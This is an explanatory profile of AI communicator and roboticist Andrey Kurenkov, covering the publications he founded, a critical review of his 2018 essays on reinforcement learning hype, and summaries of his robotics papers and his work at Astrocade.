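# Andrey Kurenkov: his AI publications, technical work and views on AI progress and risk

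## Who is Andrey Kurenkov, and what did he found?

Andrey Kurenkov is an AI engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has spent about a decade explaining AI to the public, mostly as a side project. He created and hosts Last Week in AI, a weekly news podcast. Before that he started the website Skynet Today and helped launch The Gradient, a magazine about AI research. He studied at Georgia Tech and then earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, where Silvio Savarese and Jeannette Bohg supervised his work on robotics and machine learning. In April 2023, just after finishing, he joined Astrocade, a startup where people make and play video games with AI, as a machine learning scientist. He is now its founding AI lead. He said on the Super Data Science Podcast's *How This Text-to-Video-Game AI Startup Hit 20M Users* (2026) that building a working product around AI models turned out to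 be a different job from doing research.

Much of Kurenkov's doctoral work used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error, using a reward signal that scores its actions. Astrocade relies on large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes up constantly on his podcast. The term is disputed but usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Kurenkov prefers a looser sense, in which any system that can do many different things is general to some degree. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field.

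### The blog

Kurenkov began writing about AI before his doctorate. Around 2015, after taking several machine learning classes, he wanted to know whether deep learning, then spreading quickly through the research conferences, was new or just a bigger version of the neural networks of the late 1980s. He answered in a series of posts on his personal blog, which he later said ran to 10,000 words, and then expanded them into *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning* for Skynet Today.

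He starts with drawing a line through points on a graph and works up to the Perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 model of a single neuron. A Perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training uses examples with known answers. If the output is 1 and should have been 0, the weights on the active inputs go down, and in the opposite case they go up.

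In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert explained that a single Perceptron cannot learn even the "exclusive or" function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several layers of units could do it, but Rosenblatt's training rule doesn't work for them, because the examples give the right answer only for the last layer and don't show which earlier weights caused an error. Backpropagation eventually solved this by using the chain rule from calculus to work backward layer by layer, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error.

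Kurenkov tells all this as a story for readers with no background. He warns them that he is not a leading expert and that he covers mainly American and Canadian researchers. He is already impatient with hype. He quotes an early New York Times report that the Navy expected Rosenblatt's machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence, and calls the passage "frankly ridiculous".

### The Gradient

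At Stanford, Kurenkov was invited to write for The Gradient, a magazine that had not yet launched. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *AGI Could Be Near* (2024), he recalled that a group of undergraduates had started it, possibly as a class project. They were editors and publishers and needed authors. Kurenkov wrote his article, and when the magazine still had not launched a good while later, he joined the team of about ten people to help publish it.

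The Gradient's official history gives a slightly grander account, in which a group of students and researchers at the Stanford AI Lab founded it in 2017. The editors list Kurenkov as a cofounder, which is fair if founding means launching the magazine publicly rather than having the idea for it. He believes it launched in May 2018, which matches the magazine's archive, where the first three articles are dated 1 May 2018. None of the articles from that May or June has his name on it, so the one he had been keen to publish presumably came out later. He mostly edited other researchers' writing there.

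In *A Note from the Editors*, The Gradient's founders wrote that few people outside the field understood AI research, and that popular reporting on it kept "falling back to science-fiction tropes and sensationalism". They wanted to publish overviews of current research that outsiders could follow, and to give experts a place for critical opinion. Kurenkov says that in practice the magazine became a slightly technical publication where people in the AI community talked to each other.

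The Gradient later added a podcast, which Kurenkov created, according to his biography on the Super Data Science Podcast. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning compiler engineer, became its host and producer. Its guests include researchers, investors, executives and science fiction authors, according to The Gradient's *A Platform for Discussion and Learning about AI*. Volunteers run The Gradient as a non-profit. Its newsletter page lists over 62,000 subscribers but doesn't date the figure. The magazine was still active in February 2026, when it published Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay on virtue ethics and AI alignment.

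### Skynet Today

Kurenkov founded Skynet Today and helped others launch The Gradient. He began work on Skynet Today in 2017, when OpenAI was getting splashy coverage and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had beaten the world's best players. He found much of the reporting sensationalist. He wanted a site that would "dehype" AI, as he put it on the Super Data Science Podcast, with short articles in which people who understood the technology explained what the mainstream press had missed in a news story. He recalls that the site launched with a few stories in April 2018, a month before The Gradient. That year he also published his own essays arguing that AI was overhyped.

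The name Skynet Today is a joke. Skynet is the AI system that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films, and "Today" is a typical word in newspaper titles, so the site sounds like a source of daily news about machines destroying humanity. The name had popped into Kurenkov's head, and it sounded fun and stuck, though he worried that readers might mistake the site for the kind of publication he was trying to correct.

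The site ran editorials, longer overviews, and digests of recent news. An early digest, Skynet Today's *Skynet This Week #11* (2018), covers two weeks of that October and has a section headed "Concerns & Hype". The section discusses a magazine story about an app that lets you "sue anyone by pressing a button". The editors point out that the app helps people fill in small-claims suits against large companies, which they consider a step forward. The section also discusses an AI-assisted pop album that had been hailed as the start of a new musical era. The editors say it is far too early for such talk.

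The editors thought the press worried about the wrong things, but they did take some problems with AI seriously. The same section reports, without debunking the story, that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Further down, they link to the site's latest editorial, by Limor Gultchin, headlined "The singularity isn't here yet. Biased AI is." (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence.)

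### Did Henry Kissinger provoke it?

Asked in 2024 how the site began, Kurenkov gave one example of the coverage that had annoyed him: Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, saying that AlphaGo was a sign of AGI coming, "or something". He was clearly speaking from memory. Kissinger did write about AlphaGo in an essay for The Atlantic, but the dates don't fit Kurenkov's account.

Henry Kissinger's essay "How the Enlightenment Ends" cannot have inspired Skynet Today if Kurenkov is right that work on the site began in 2017. No trace of the essay has been found from before 15 May 2018, when a personal blog post, *How the Enlightenment Ends by Henry Kissinger* (2018), recommended it. The GovLab's *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018) quoted from it four days later. Kurenkov recalls that the site went online in April 2018, and the numbering of its digests gives that date some support.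 The digests were fortnightly and number 11 ended on 22 October, so the first would have appeared in late May or early June, close to when he remembers the newsletter starting. A launch a few weeks later than he remembers would not change the conclusion, because the site was already in preparation the year before.

Kurenkov might have been thinking of an earlier remark. Kissinger told an MIT audience that his interest in AI dated from a 2016 conference talk on AlphaGo, according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), so he could have said something in passing in 2017. But the Atlantic essay was his first major public statement on the subject. More likely, Kurenkov was looking back after six years and misremembered a famous essay from just after the launch as one of the causes of the general irritation before it.

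The paraphrase is also loose. Kissinger's *How the Enlightenment Ends* expresses plenty of alarm about machines that teach themselves, but it never claims that a Go program shows AGI to be close. Kissinger notes that researchers now want a "generally intelligent" AI that can work in many fields, and he asks where AI will be in five years if AlphaZero, another self-taught program, could master chess in a few hours. But he doubts that such machines think at all, and describes what they do as "unprecedented memorization and computation". A technical reader could still object to the leap from a program that plays a board game under fixed rules to the future of human consciousness. The essay is therefore a decent example of what Skynet Today was meant to address, though it can't be the reason the site exists.

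### Last Week in AI

For a while during his doctorate, Kurenkov was editing for The Gradient, running Skynet Today, and helping to launch a blog for the Stanford AI Lab (in 2019, he thinks). "It turns out doing all this is a lot," he told the Super Data Science Podcast. At some point he did not specify, the team wound down the articles on Skynet Today and kept the news digest, which became the newsletter Last Week in AI. Skynet Today is still the name of the legal entity, and Kurenkov still says "brought to you by Skynet Today" on his podcast, partly out of habit, he suspects. The Skynet Today website mostly sends visitors to Last Week in AI, whose subscription page lists Skynet Today as the publisher and Kurenkov as its founder and the person who now mainly runs it.

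The podcast began in March 2020. Kurenkov's first co-host was Sharon Zhou, a friend who was also doing a doctorate at Stanford. Jeremie Harris replaced her around the beginning of 2023, when a startup was taking up too much of her time. Harris runs Gladstone AI, an AI policy company, and has a background in physics. He takes the lead on chips and policy. He and Kurenkov disagree about the risk of human extinction. An older biography of Kurenkov on The Gradient's website says he co-hosts a show called "Let's Talk AI", which was probably an earlier title for the same podcast.

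Each episode runs to about two hours, and in 2024 Kurenkov put the usual load at 30 stories. The order at that time was:

1. tools and applications that ordinary people can use
2. business news, including funding and what he called "OpenAI drama"
3. open-source projects and newly released models
4. research
5. policy and safety
6. synthetic media and art

Because listeners come for different things, Kurenkov preferred fixed sections to a block of headlines at the top, with timestamps so people could skip ahead. In 2026 he told the Super Data Science Podcast that Last Week in AI now spends more time on products people use every day, such as updates to ChatGPT and Claude, than it used to, when it focused more on business and technical news. Jon Krohn, who hosts the Super Data Science Podcast and has filled in as a co-host on Last Week in AI, described watching Kurenkov silently delete later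 stories from the shared running order during recording as time ran out.

In 2024 Kurenkov was still editing every episode of the podcast himself, and he described it as "pretty much just me and Jeremie", with no company behind it.

In the summer of 2024, Kurenkov said that the podcast had one or two thousand listeners from 2020 to the end of 2022. After ChatGPT came out, he said, the numbers "just shot up" in early 2023 without any advertising. Krohn suggested a figure of around 20,000 listeners an episode for mid-2024, and Kurenkov replied "About that", adding that it varied. Krohn had run sponsored messages on the show for six months, so he had some basis for the estimate, but it is not a published statistic. He also put the newsletter at 30,000 to 40,000 subscribers. Kurenkov credits ChatGPT for the podcast's growth, and a tenfold rise in so short a time suggests a cause outside the podcast.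 However, Harris joined at the same time, so his contribution is hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

Krohn said in June 2026 that the podcast had passed 300 episodes, but the show's own numbering had only reached the 240s. He may have been thinking of the newsletter, which has a separate and older count. Kurenkov put that count at about 275 in mid-2024, and at one issue a week it would have passed 300 early in 2025. Or Krohn may have estimated from the podcast's weekly schedule, since a show that started in March 2020 and never missed a week would have reached about 325 episodes by June 2026. Unnumbered early episodes could also account for some of the gap. The show's own numbering is the safer figure, at least for numbered episodes.

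The last firm evidence that the podcast was running dates from June 2026, and its status at the end of the year is unconfirmed. In June, Kurenkov and Harris were still recording every week and running over time. Kurenkov said he had recently had to leave several times for a morning meeting at Astrocade, so Harris finished the last two minutes alone.

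## Why did he argue in 2018 that AI was overhyped, and has the argument held up?

In 2018 Kurenkov argued that the most celebrated AI successes of the previous five years, all programs that had learned to play games by trial and error, were less impressive than they looked. He made the case in a two-part essay for The Gradient, *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* and *How to fix reinforcement learning*, shortly before starting his doctorate. Skynet Today ran an expanded extract, *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, in which he wrote that he wanted to "fight against all the unwarranted hype" about AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had taught itself to play Go better than any human.

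He made three claims: that learning from scratch is inefficient, that it may never produce complex skills, and that AlphaGo was not a sign of imminent AGI. The claims about efficiency and AGI have held up fairly well, but evidence against the claim about complex skills appeared within months.

### Learning a board game without the rules

Kurenkov opens with a story in which a friend invites you to play a board game, and you have never played a game of any kind. The friend tells you which moves are legal but not what they mean or how the scoring works. After a few weeks and thousands of losses, you barely manage to win. Kurenkov points out that nobody would choose to learn this way, yet most RL systems did.

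Kurenkov uses "pure RL" to mean RL in which the agent (the program that is learning) starts with no prior experience or instruction. It is given the possible actions and has to learn everything else from the reward. In many games the reward comes only at the end, so the agent has to learn from a win or a loss which of its moves mattered.

AlphaGo Zero was the most famous example. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. A neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which gives a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays a whole game against itself like this, and the result, z, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training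 then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p

The first term shrinks as the network's estimate gets closer to the actual result, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities get closer to those from the search. There is also a small penalty on large weights. A better network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero had more information than the player in Kurenkov's story. DeepMind gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, including how to score a finished game, and it used them to look ahead. Kurenkov mentions in the extract that humans coded the rules by hand, and a footnote to the essay counts methods that come with a model of their environment as pure RL "for brevity". That choice needs more discussion than a footnote gives it, because much of the story's absurdity comes from the player not knowing how the scoring works.

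### "The hardest easy problem"

Kurenkov expected readers to reply that pure RL obviously works, because it had beaten the best humans. His answer was that these games are easier for computers than they look. According to him, Go has every property that makes a task easy to learn:

- deterministic (a move always has the same effect)
- discrete (play consists of separate moves and positions)
- static (the board doesn't change while a player thinks)
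- fully observable (nothing is hidden)
- fully known (the rules are available in advance)
- single-agent
- episodic
- cheap and easy to simulate
- easy to score

Kurenkov concludes that Go "might be the hardest easy problem, but it's still an easy problem". He argues that the only hard thing about it is its huge branching factor, the number of moves available at each turn.

Two items on Kurenkov's list are wrong or at least don't support his argument. Go is not single-agent. Silver and colleagues treat it as a two-player game, and the second player matters a great deal because a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. In reinforcement learning, "episodic" usually means that a task comes in separate runs that end, which is true of Go but also of the video game Dota 2, which Kurenkov says is not episodic. In an older textbook sense, the word means that each decision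 stands alone, which isn't true of Go either.

He also makes a smaller error in the extract, where he describes AlphaGo Zero's games as needing no memory of earlier positions. Go forbids certain repetitions, so the network's input had to include the seven previous positions as well as the current one. None of this makes Go a good model of the real world, because it still has no randomness, no hidden pieces and a perfect simulator that takes little compute to run.

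Kurenkov's next example is DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. He credits it with reviving RL research almost by itself. But it did well mostly at games that depend on reflexes, and failed at Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to explore rooms, find keys and avoid traps. He wrote that, five years later, no pure RL method had solved the Atari games that need reasoning and memory, and that the successful methods had used instructions or demonstrations.

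Dota 2, a fast team game with hidden information, was a harder case for him. OpenAI's bots had just beaten a human team at a five-against-five version, which he calls far more impressive than Go or Atari in the Gradient essay. He objects that the bots played through a software interface, without needing perception or motor control, and that training took 256 GPUs, 128,000 CPU cores and thousands of years' worth of play. The Skynet Today extract, though, still describes Dota 2 as "far beyond our grasp right now". Both pieces date from 2018, so that judgment did not last long.

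He also gave the bots too much credit by describing them as needing no human knowledge. OpenAI's engineers had designed extra rewards for things that good players care about, such as kills and gold. Those rewards are a form of instruction, and mentioning them would have helped his argument.

### Four faults and some remedies

Kurenkov calls starting from scratch "a primary reason" for four faults of current AI:

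1. It is data-hungry, because the agent has to rediscover things that someone could have told it.
2. It is opaque, because a large network that learns whatever it likes from a reward is hard to explain or predict.
3. It is narrow, because an agent that learns every skill separately can't carry much from one to the next.
4. It is brittle, because it copes with unfamiliar inputs only after huge amounts of training, and even then breaks easily.

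Only the first follows directly from the definition of pure RL. In 2018, plenty of AI that learned from human-labeled examples was opaque and brittle too. LLMs learn from human text and are still hard to explain. There is some evidence of brittleness in Go itself. In January 2023, an amateur player beat KataGo and Leela Zero, two very strong programs trained by self-play, by luring them into building a ring of stones and then capturing it. It is unclear whether training on human games would have prevented this.

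The second essay is about remedies, mainly meta-learning and zero-shot learning. In meta-learning, an agent practices many related tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. In zero-shot learning, an agent gets instructions for a new task and performs it without practice. In the board game example, a meta-learning agent would draw on other games it had played but wouldn't ask for the rules, while a zero-shot agent would ask for the rules but wouldn't improve after its first attempt. People learn from both experience and instructions, so Kurenkov favors hybrids of the two methods.

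His main example of how to build instruction into the mathematics is DeepMind's 2015 work on universal value functions. An ordinary value function, V(s), estimates the long-term reward an agent can expect from a state s. The universal version, V(s, g), also takes a goal g as input. Suppose a robot has learned to reach a kitchen. Its ordinary value function rates each position by how promising it is for reaching the kitchen, so it is useless for reaching the laboratory. With V(s, g), an engineer can train one network on many destinations, and the network may then give sensible values for a new destination entered as g. But the network still starts with random weights and has to learn from rewards what a goal means, so the method supplies instruction but not prior experience.

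Kurenkov thought researchers were neglecting this kind of work, and he counted citations to show it. The universal value function paper had 72 citations after three years, while the AlphaGo Zero paper had 406 after one. (He calls 72 "about a third" of 406, but it is less than a fifth, which makes his point stronger.) He ended by committing his own time to methods that go beyond pure RL, and some of his doctoral research was on agents that learn from teachers.

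### How slow was AlphaGo Zero?

Nearly every part of Kurenkov's caption for a chart of AlphaGo Zero's progress is doubtful. He wrote that the program needed a whole day and thousands of lifetimes' worth of games to reach an Elo rating of 0, "which even the weakest human can achieve easily". Elo ratings measure relative strength, and a player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four.

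DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, once for three days and once for 40 days with a larger network. Kurenkov's chart, taken from the blog post *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), shows the 40-day run. A day may be roughly right as the time that run took to reach a rating of 0, though a single day is hard to read on a 40-day chart. It is wrong for the three-day run in the paper. Within 24 hours, that program was beating a version that Silver and colleagues had trained on human games. DeepMind had earlier rated a weaker network, also trained on human games and playing without search, at about 1,500, so AlphaGo Zero must have passed 0 well before the first day was over.

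An Elo rating of 0 also represents some skill at Go, though Kurenkov seems to have read it as none. Silver and colleagues tied their scale to the ratings of existing Go programs, including GNU Go, which had a rating of 431 and a rank of 5 kyu on a popular Go server. Human ranks start at 30 kyu for beginners and count down as players improve, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. A player rated 0 should beat GNU Go about once in 13 games, which is far beyond someone who has just learned the rules. Ratings at the bottom of the scale are uncertain, however, because they are based on games between early versions of the same program.

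The 40-day run produced 29 million games, or about 725,000 a day. Someone who played one game every day for 60 years would finish about 22,000, so each day of training produced roughly 33 lifetimes' worth of games. The total is even smaller when measured by thinking time, because the program spent only 0.4 seconds on each move. McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, estimates that the whole three-day run of 4.9 million games amounted to about eight years of thinking.

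Even so, 33 lifetimes is very slow by human standards, and the corrected figure still strongly supports the claim that pure RL is inefficient. Kurenkov cites a Berkeley study which found that people learn video games much faster than RL agents, partly because people draw on prior experience.

He had less support for his suggestion that AlphaGo Zero could have started from human games and still reached the same level. DeepMind had built a similar program, AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and learning algorithm but started from human games and used some handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. The two programs differed in more than their starting point, but this is the nearest thing to a direct test, and the result counts against his suggestion. A network trained only on human games did play better at first, but the self-taught one then overtook it.

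### Can learning from scratch produce complex skills?

In the second essay Kurenkov writes that the flaw "may limit" RL from solving any truly complex problem. One of his best examples was Montezuma's Revenge, but RL made progress on the game almost at once. In October 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI published Random Network Distillation, a method whose agent beat the average human score without any demonstrations and sometimes finished the first level. One network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts poorly on screens unlike those it has seen before, so the size of its error can serve as a bonus reward for reaching somewhere new.

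This counts against Kurenkov, since the agent had neither prior experience nor instruction. He can claim some credit, because he recommended curiosity as one way forward in the second Gradient essay, and the bonus is a form of artificial curiosity. But the bonus only improved the reward, and the agent still learned from scratch. OpenAI's Dota bots beat the world champions in 2019. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, also learning from scratch, passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set.

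All of these are games, which are easy to simulate and have clear scores, and Kurenkov had accepted that pure RL could be useful there. He was more worried about its use in driving and conversation. Even in games, the record is mixed. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, but it was first trained to imitate recordings of human players.

Language models provide the best evidence for his argument. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, could attempt a new task from a written instruction or a few examples. He had wanted this kind of learning, called zero-shot and few-shot learning, to become the default, although he had not suggested achieving it by training a huge model on internet text.

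RL then returned as a further stage after this training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with an experimental version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by rewarding an LLM for correct answers, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. This was not pure RL in Kurenkov's sense, though the name recalls AlphaGo Zero, because the LLM had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on several thousand example solutions before applying RL. Much as Kurenkov would have predicted, RL was practical because the model had prior knowledge, and demonstrations made its reasoning easier to read.

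His stronger suggestion, that pure RL can't reach complex skills at all, remains unproven. Nobody has needed to find out whether it's true, because starting from human text works so much better.

### Was AlphaGo a sign of AGI?

Some people who worried about AI had taken the original AlphaGo as a sign that little time was left. Kurenkov thought people could safely dismiss predictions of imminent AGI "based only on AlphaGo's success". Others held similar views. A contributor to Communications of the ACM called mastering Go a great accomplishment but "quite far from everything", and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Scientific American that the field needed more research outside board games. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quoted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying in December 2018 that board games were "quite easy in some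 ways" and the real world much trickier.

Kurenkov's charge of narrowness needs qualifying. He compares AlphaGo Zero to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an expensive system built to play a game and "nothing else". But DeepMind had already introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaZero could learn Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm, given only the rules of each. It overtook the leading chess program after four hours of training and the leading shogi program after two, according to DeepMind (2018).

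Kurenkov replies in the extract that the program learns the three games separately. He attributes this to AlphaGo Zero, but that program played only Go. He is right that each trained network is narrow, since the one that plays chess can't play Go. The learning method is much less narrow, and he concedes that it is more general than Deep Blue's, but he still thought it could handle little beyond two-player games on a grid. In 2019 DeepMind proved him wrong with MuZero, a successor that learned Atari games as well as the three board games, without being told the rules.

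Kurenkov was right that AlphaGo didn't show AGI was close. The systems that later made people take AGI seriously were trained on human text, and a reader in 2018 could not have predicted them from a Go program. That was no reason to think AGI was far away, and Kurenkov himself later changed his mind about how near it might be. He went too far in the extract when he wrote that AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero represented "little if any progress" on the truly hard problems of AI, because trial and error with an automatic check on the result turned out to be a good way to teach a language model mathematics.

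## What has he built as a roboticist and at the startup Astrocade?

During his doctorate, Kurenkov worked on getting robots to learn from imperfect advice, dig objects out of heaps, and predict where things had moved in a house. At Astrocade he works on software that turns a written request into a video game.

Four papers show the main lines of Kurenkov's robotics research. He is listed first on three, two of them with a co-author who contributed equally. He is listed second on the fourth, but the first two authors contributed equally and are listed alphabetically.

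### Learning from bad teachers

Kurenkov had argued in 2018 that AI should stop learning everything from scratch. A year later, Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues (2019), in *AC-Teach*, gave a simulated robot several teachers. A teacher here is a short program that an engineer writes for part of a task, such as moving the gripper to a cube and closing it. Programs like this are often easy to write even when nobody can write one for the whole task. But they may help only in some situations, leave part of the task uncovered, or undo each other's work. They are also available only during training, so the robot has to end up with a good policy of its own. (A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes.)

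The method uses two neural networks. The actor is the robot's own policy. The critic estimates how much reward will eventually follow from an action. Switching off random parts of the critic gives a slightly different estimate each time, and the spread of the estimates shows how unsure it is. At each step of training:

1. The actor and every teacher propose an action.
2. The critic scores each proposal once, with random parts switched off, and picks the highest score. An action with an uncertain value will sometimes score well by luck, so the robot tries it and learns more about it.
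3. The critic scores the winner 50 times, and does the same for the new proposal from whichever source the robot followed on the previous step. It uses the two sets of scores to estimate the probability that switching would be better.
4. The robot switches only if this probability reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.6 and shrinks by 1% for each step the robot stays with the same source.

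The probability in the third step is

P(new is better) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and spread of the new proposal's scores, μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the old one, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the new action averages 10 and the old one 9. If both spreads are 2, the probability is about 0.64 and the robot switches. If both are 4, it is about 0.57, and the robot stays where it is unless the threshold has already dropped. This stops it from dithering between two teachers that pull in opposite directions. After about 19 steps the threshold falls below even odds, so the commitment wears off.

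Kurenkov and Mandlekar's team tested this on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point visits the corners of a square in a random order, with one teacher per corner. In the second, a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down somewhere else. In the third, the arm grabs a hook and uses it to sweep a cube to a target. The team compared AC-Teach with RL without teachers, with picking a source at random, with a critic that doesn't measure its own uncertainty, and with a separate network that learns whom to follow.

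AC-Teach generally learned faster than the alternatives and performed better by the end, though the results are mostly shown as curves on charts, which makes the advantage hard to quantify. In the most informative test, the robot had only a noisy version of the "pick" teacher for the cube task, so it had to work out the placing by itself. AC-Teach performed almost as well as a noisy teacher that knew the whole task, while none of the alternatives learned anything useful. It also learned to ignore a teacher designed to move away from the goal.

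Surprisingly, adding noise to the teachers' actions sometimes helped, probably because the robot then saw a wider variety of situations. However, committing to a teacher made no difference in the corner task, and changing how the critic learns made no difference in the two robot-arm tasks. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers changed some of the settings for measuring uncertainty.

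### Digging through a heap

The next problem was finding a particular object under a pile of others. In *Mechanical Search*, Danielczuk, Kurenkov and colleagues (2019) used a real two-armed robot and a simulator. One neural network divides an image of the bin into separate objects, and another compares each object with pictures of the target. The robot then grasps an object, lifts it with a suction cup, or pushes it, and looks again.

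Neural networks handled the seeing and the grasping, but the choice of which object to move next followed simple hand-written rules. The researchers tested five rules on 3,000 simulated heaps each, which made 15,000 trials. On the real robot, each rule got 50 attempts at heaps of 15 household items, and so did a person who saw the same images and chose which object to push or grasp:

| Who or what chose the object | Success | Average actions when successful |
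|---|---|---|
| Random order | 92% | 10.9 |
| Target if visible, otherwise random | 90% | 6.7 |
| The same, with pushing | 98% | 6.3 |
| Target if visible, otherwise largest | 94% | 4.9 |
| The same, with pushing | 96% | 6.0 |
| Human | 98% | 3.1 |

With 50 attempts each, the differences in success rate mean little. The abstract's figure of "over 95%" fits only the two pushing rules on the real robot, since no rule did better than about 94% in simulation. The number of actions is more informative. Removing the largest object first roughly halved the number of actions compared with a random order, which makes sense because the largest object is the most likely to be hiding the target. The person still needed 37% fewer actions than the best rule. People pushed in 26% of their actions, compared with 6% for the rules that allowed pushing, and their pushes spread out the whole heap.

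In a follow-up, *Visuomotor Mechanical Search* (2020), Kurenkov, Taglic and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated arm to uncover a partly hidden object by pushing, and to adjust its movement as the heap shifted. The reward rose as more of the target became visible and fell when other objects moved needlessly, to keep the arm from just scattering everything.

Kurenkov and his coauthors reused the AC-Teach method with three crude teachers, which push in a straight line, a zigzag or a spiral. During training, they gave the critic the exact position of every object, while the actor got only what a camera and the arm's own sensors might provide. The critic could use this extra information because it isn't needed after training. They also gave the actor a map of where the visible parts of the target were relative to the gripper, so it didn't have to learn to recognize every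 possible object.

The arm learned to make targets considerably easier to grasp within 8,000 actions, while the standard algorithm, without teachers or a critic that had information the arm lacked, learned nothing in that time. The arm came close to the teachers' results and disturbed the heap less, even though the teachers had access to every object's location. Two common failures were moving back and forth without changing anything and stopping near the target without touching the objects on top of it. All of this was in simulation, and the simulator identified the target's pixels, which a real robot would have to do itself.

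### Where did the mug go?

Kurenkov's last doctoral project was set in a whole house rather than a bin. In *Modeling Dynamic Environments with Scene Graph Memory*, Kurenkov, Lingelbach and colleagues (2023) asked how a robot should look for an object when people keep moving things and the robot has seen only part of the house.

They used a scene graph, a network in which points stand for rooms, furniture and objects, and links record relations such as "inside" or "on top of". The robot's memory is one large graph of everything it has seen, including links that may no longer be true. The graph records when and how often the robot saw each link, and how often the link changed. It also includes guessed links, such as one from a mug to a cabinet the robot hasn't checked. A neural network passes information between neighboring points and gives each possible location a probability. It compares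 the locations with each other because a mug on the shelf can't also be in the cabinet.

No suitable test existed, so the team built a simulator. They counted how often each kind of object appears on each kind of furniture in two existing collections of virtual houses. The simulator starts from those frequencies and varies them for each house and each individual object, so two mugs can have different usual places.

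The network trained on 100 houses and was then tested on finding objects in new ones. In the harder version, where objects could also appear and disappear, it chose the right piece of furniture 35.1% of the time. Choosing at random scored 4.6%, always guessing the last place the robot saw the object scored 28.2%, and a statistical method that combined the table with the robot's observations scored 28.6%. The practical upper limit was 45.4%, the score of an "oracle" that knew each house's movement patterns. The network closed a bit more than a third of the gap between the best alternative and that limit.

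The network lost its advantage in the task that matters most to someone looking for a lost object, in which the robot could keep looking until it found the object. In the harder version, the network needed 3.57 looks on average and the statistical method needed 3.47. When the set of objects stayed fixed, the network did better, with 3.19 looks against 3.61. It also won easily in a further test on a grid-based model of what was apparently a single house, with 1.56 looks against 5.06, but the results from many different houses are a better guide.

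The network relied heavily on prior knowledge. Without the table of typical locations, its accuracy fell to 26.7%, worse than always guessing the last known place. This fits Kurenkov's 2018 argument, but the test favored prior knowledge because the simulator had used the same table to generate the houses. Kurenkov and colleagues suggested that an LLM could supply this kind of knowledge instead.

By 2026, according to Kurenkov, humanoid robot companies were adapting the technology behind LLMs into models that take in images and language and produce movements. Researchers still use scene graphs as memory. *Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs* (2026) uses them to help robots remember relevant objects outside their field of view, and suggests adding them to future models that turn images and language into movements. *A Review Of Robotic World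 Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a robot that can find an object from a request in everyday language, even after someone has moved it. In 2023, Kurenkov's team were pleased that a single graph let them avoid recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step and can be hard to train. That choice looks less settled now, because *Open-World Object Motion Anticipation via Meta-Learned Semantic Adaptation* (2026) gives every object in its graph a recurrent memory.

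When Krohn brought up AC-Teach on the Super Data Science Podcast in 2024, Kurenkov said he liked his own research but it "wasn't necessarily groundbreaking". That seems about right. The papers are careful and build on each other, but the experiments in the two that used RL were done only in simulation.

### From prepared parts to written code

Brothers Ali and Amir Sadeghian founded Astrocade in 2022, according to Fortune (2026). Kurenkov, who had been in the same Stanford lab as Amir, joined the company in April 2023. He wanted to work at a startup where he could affect the product, and he liked the idea of helping people make things with AI. He played video games but had done little game development, partly because it took so much coding.

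At the time, LLMs could write small functions and very simple games such as Snake, but they couldn't reliably produce something like a level of Mario, let alone a multiplayer game. So Astrocade built scaffolding, which is software around an AI model that makes up for what the model can't yet do. If someone asked for a pink dragon that breathed fire and had a lot of health, the system interpreted the request, passed parts of the job to different models, and created a dragon with the right settings in Astrocade's own game engine. Much of Kurenkov's work in 2024 was on turning requests into game elements in this way. When the engine didn't support a request, the system could only create the closest thing available.

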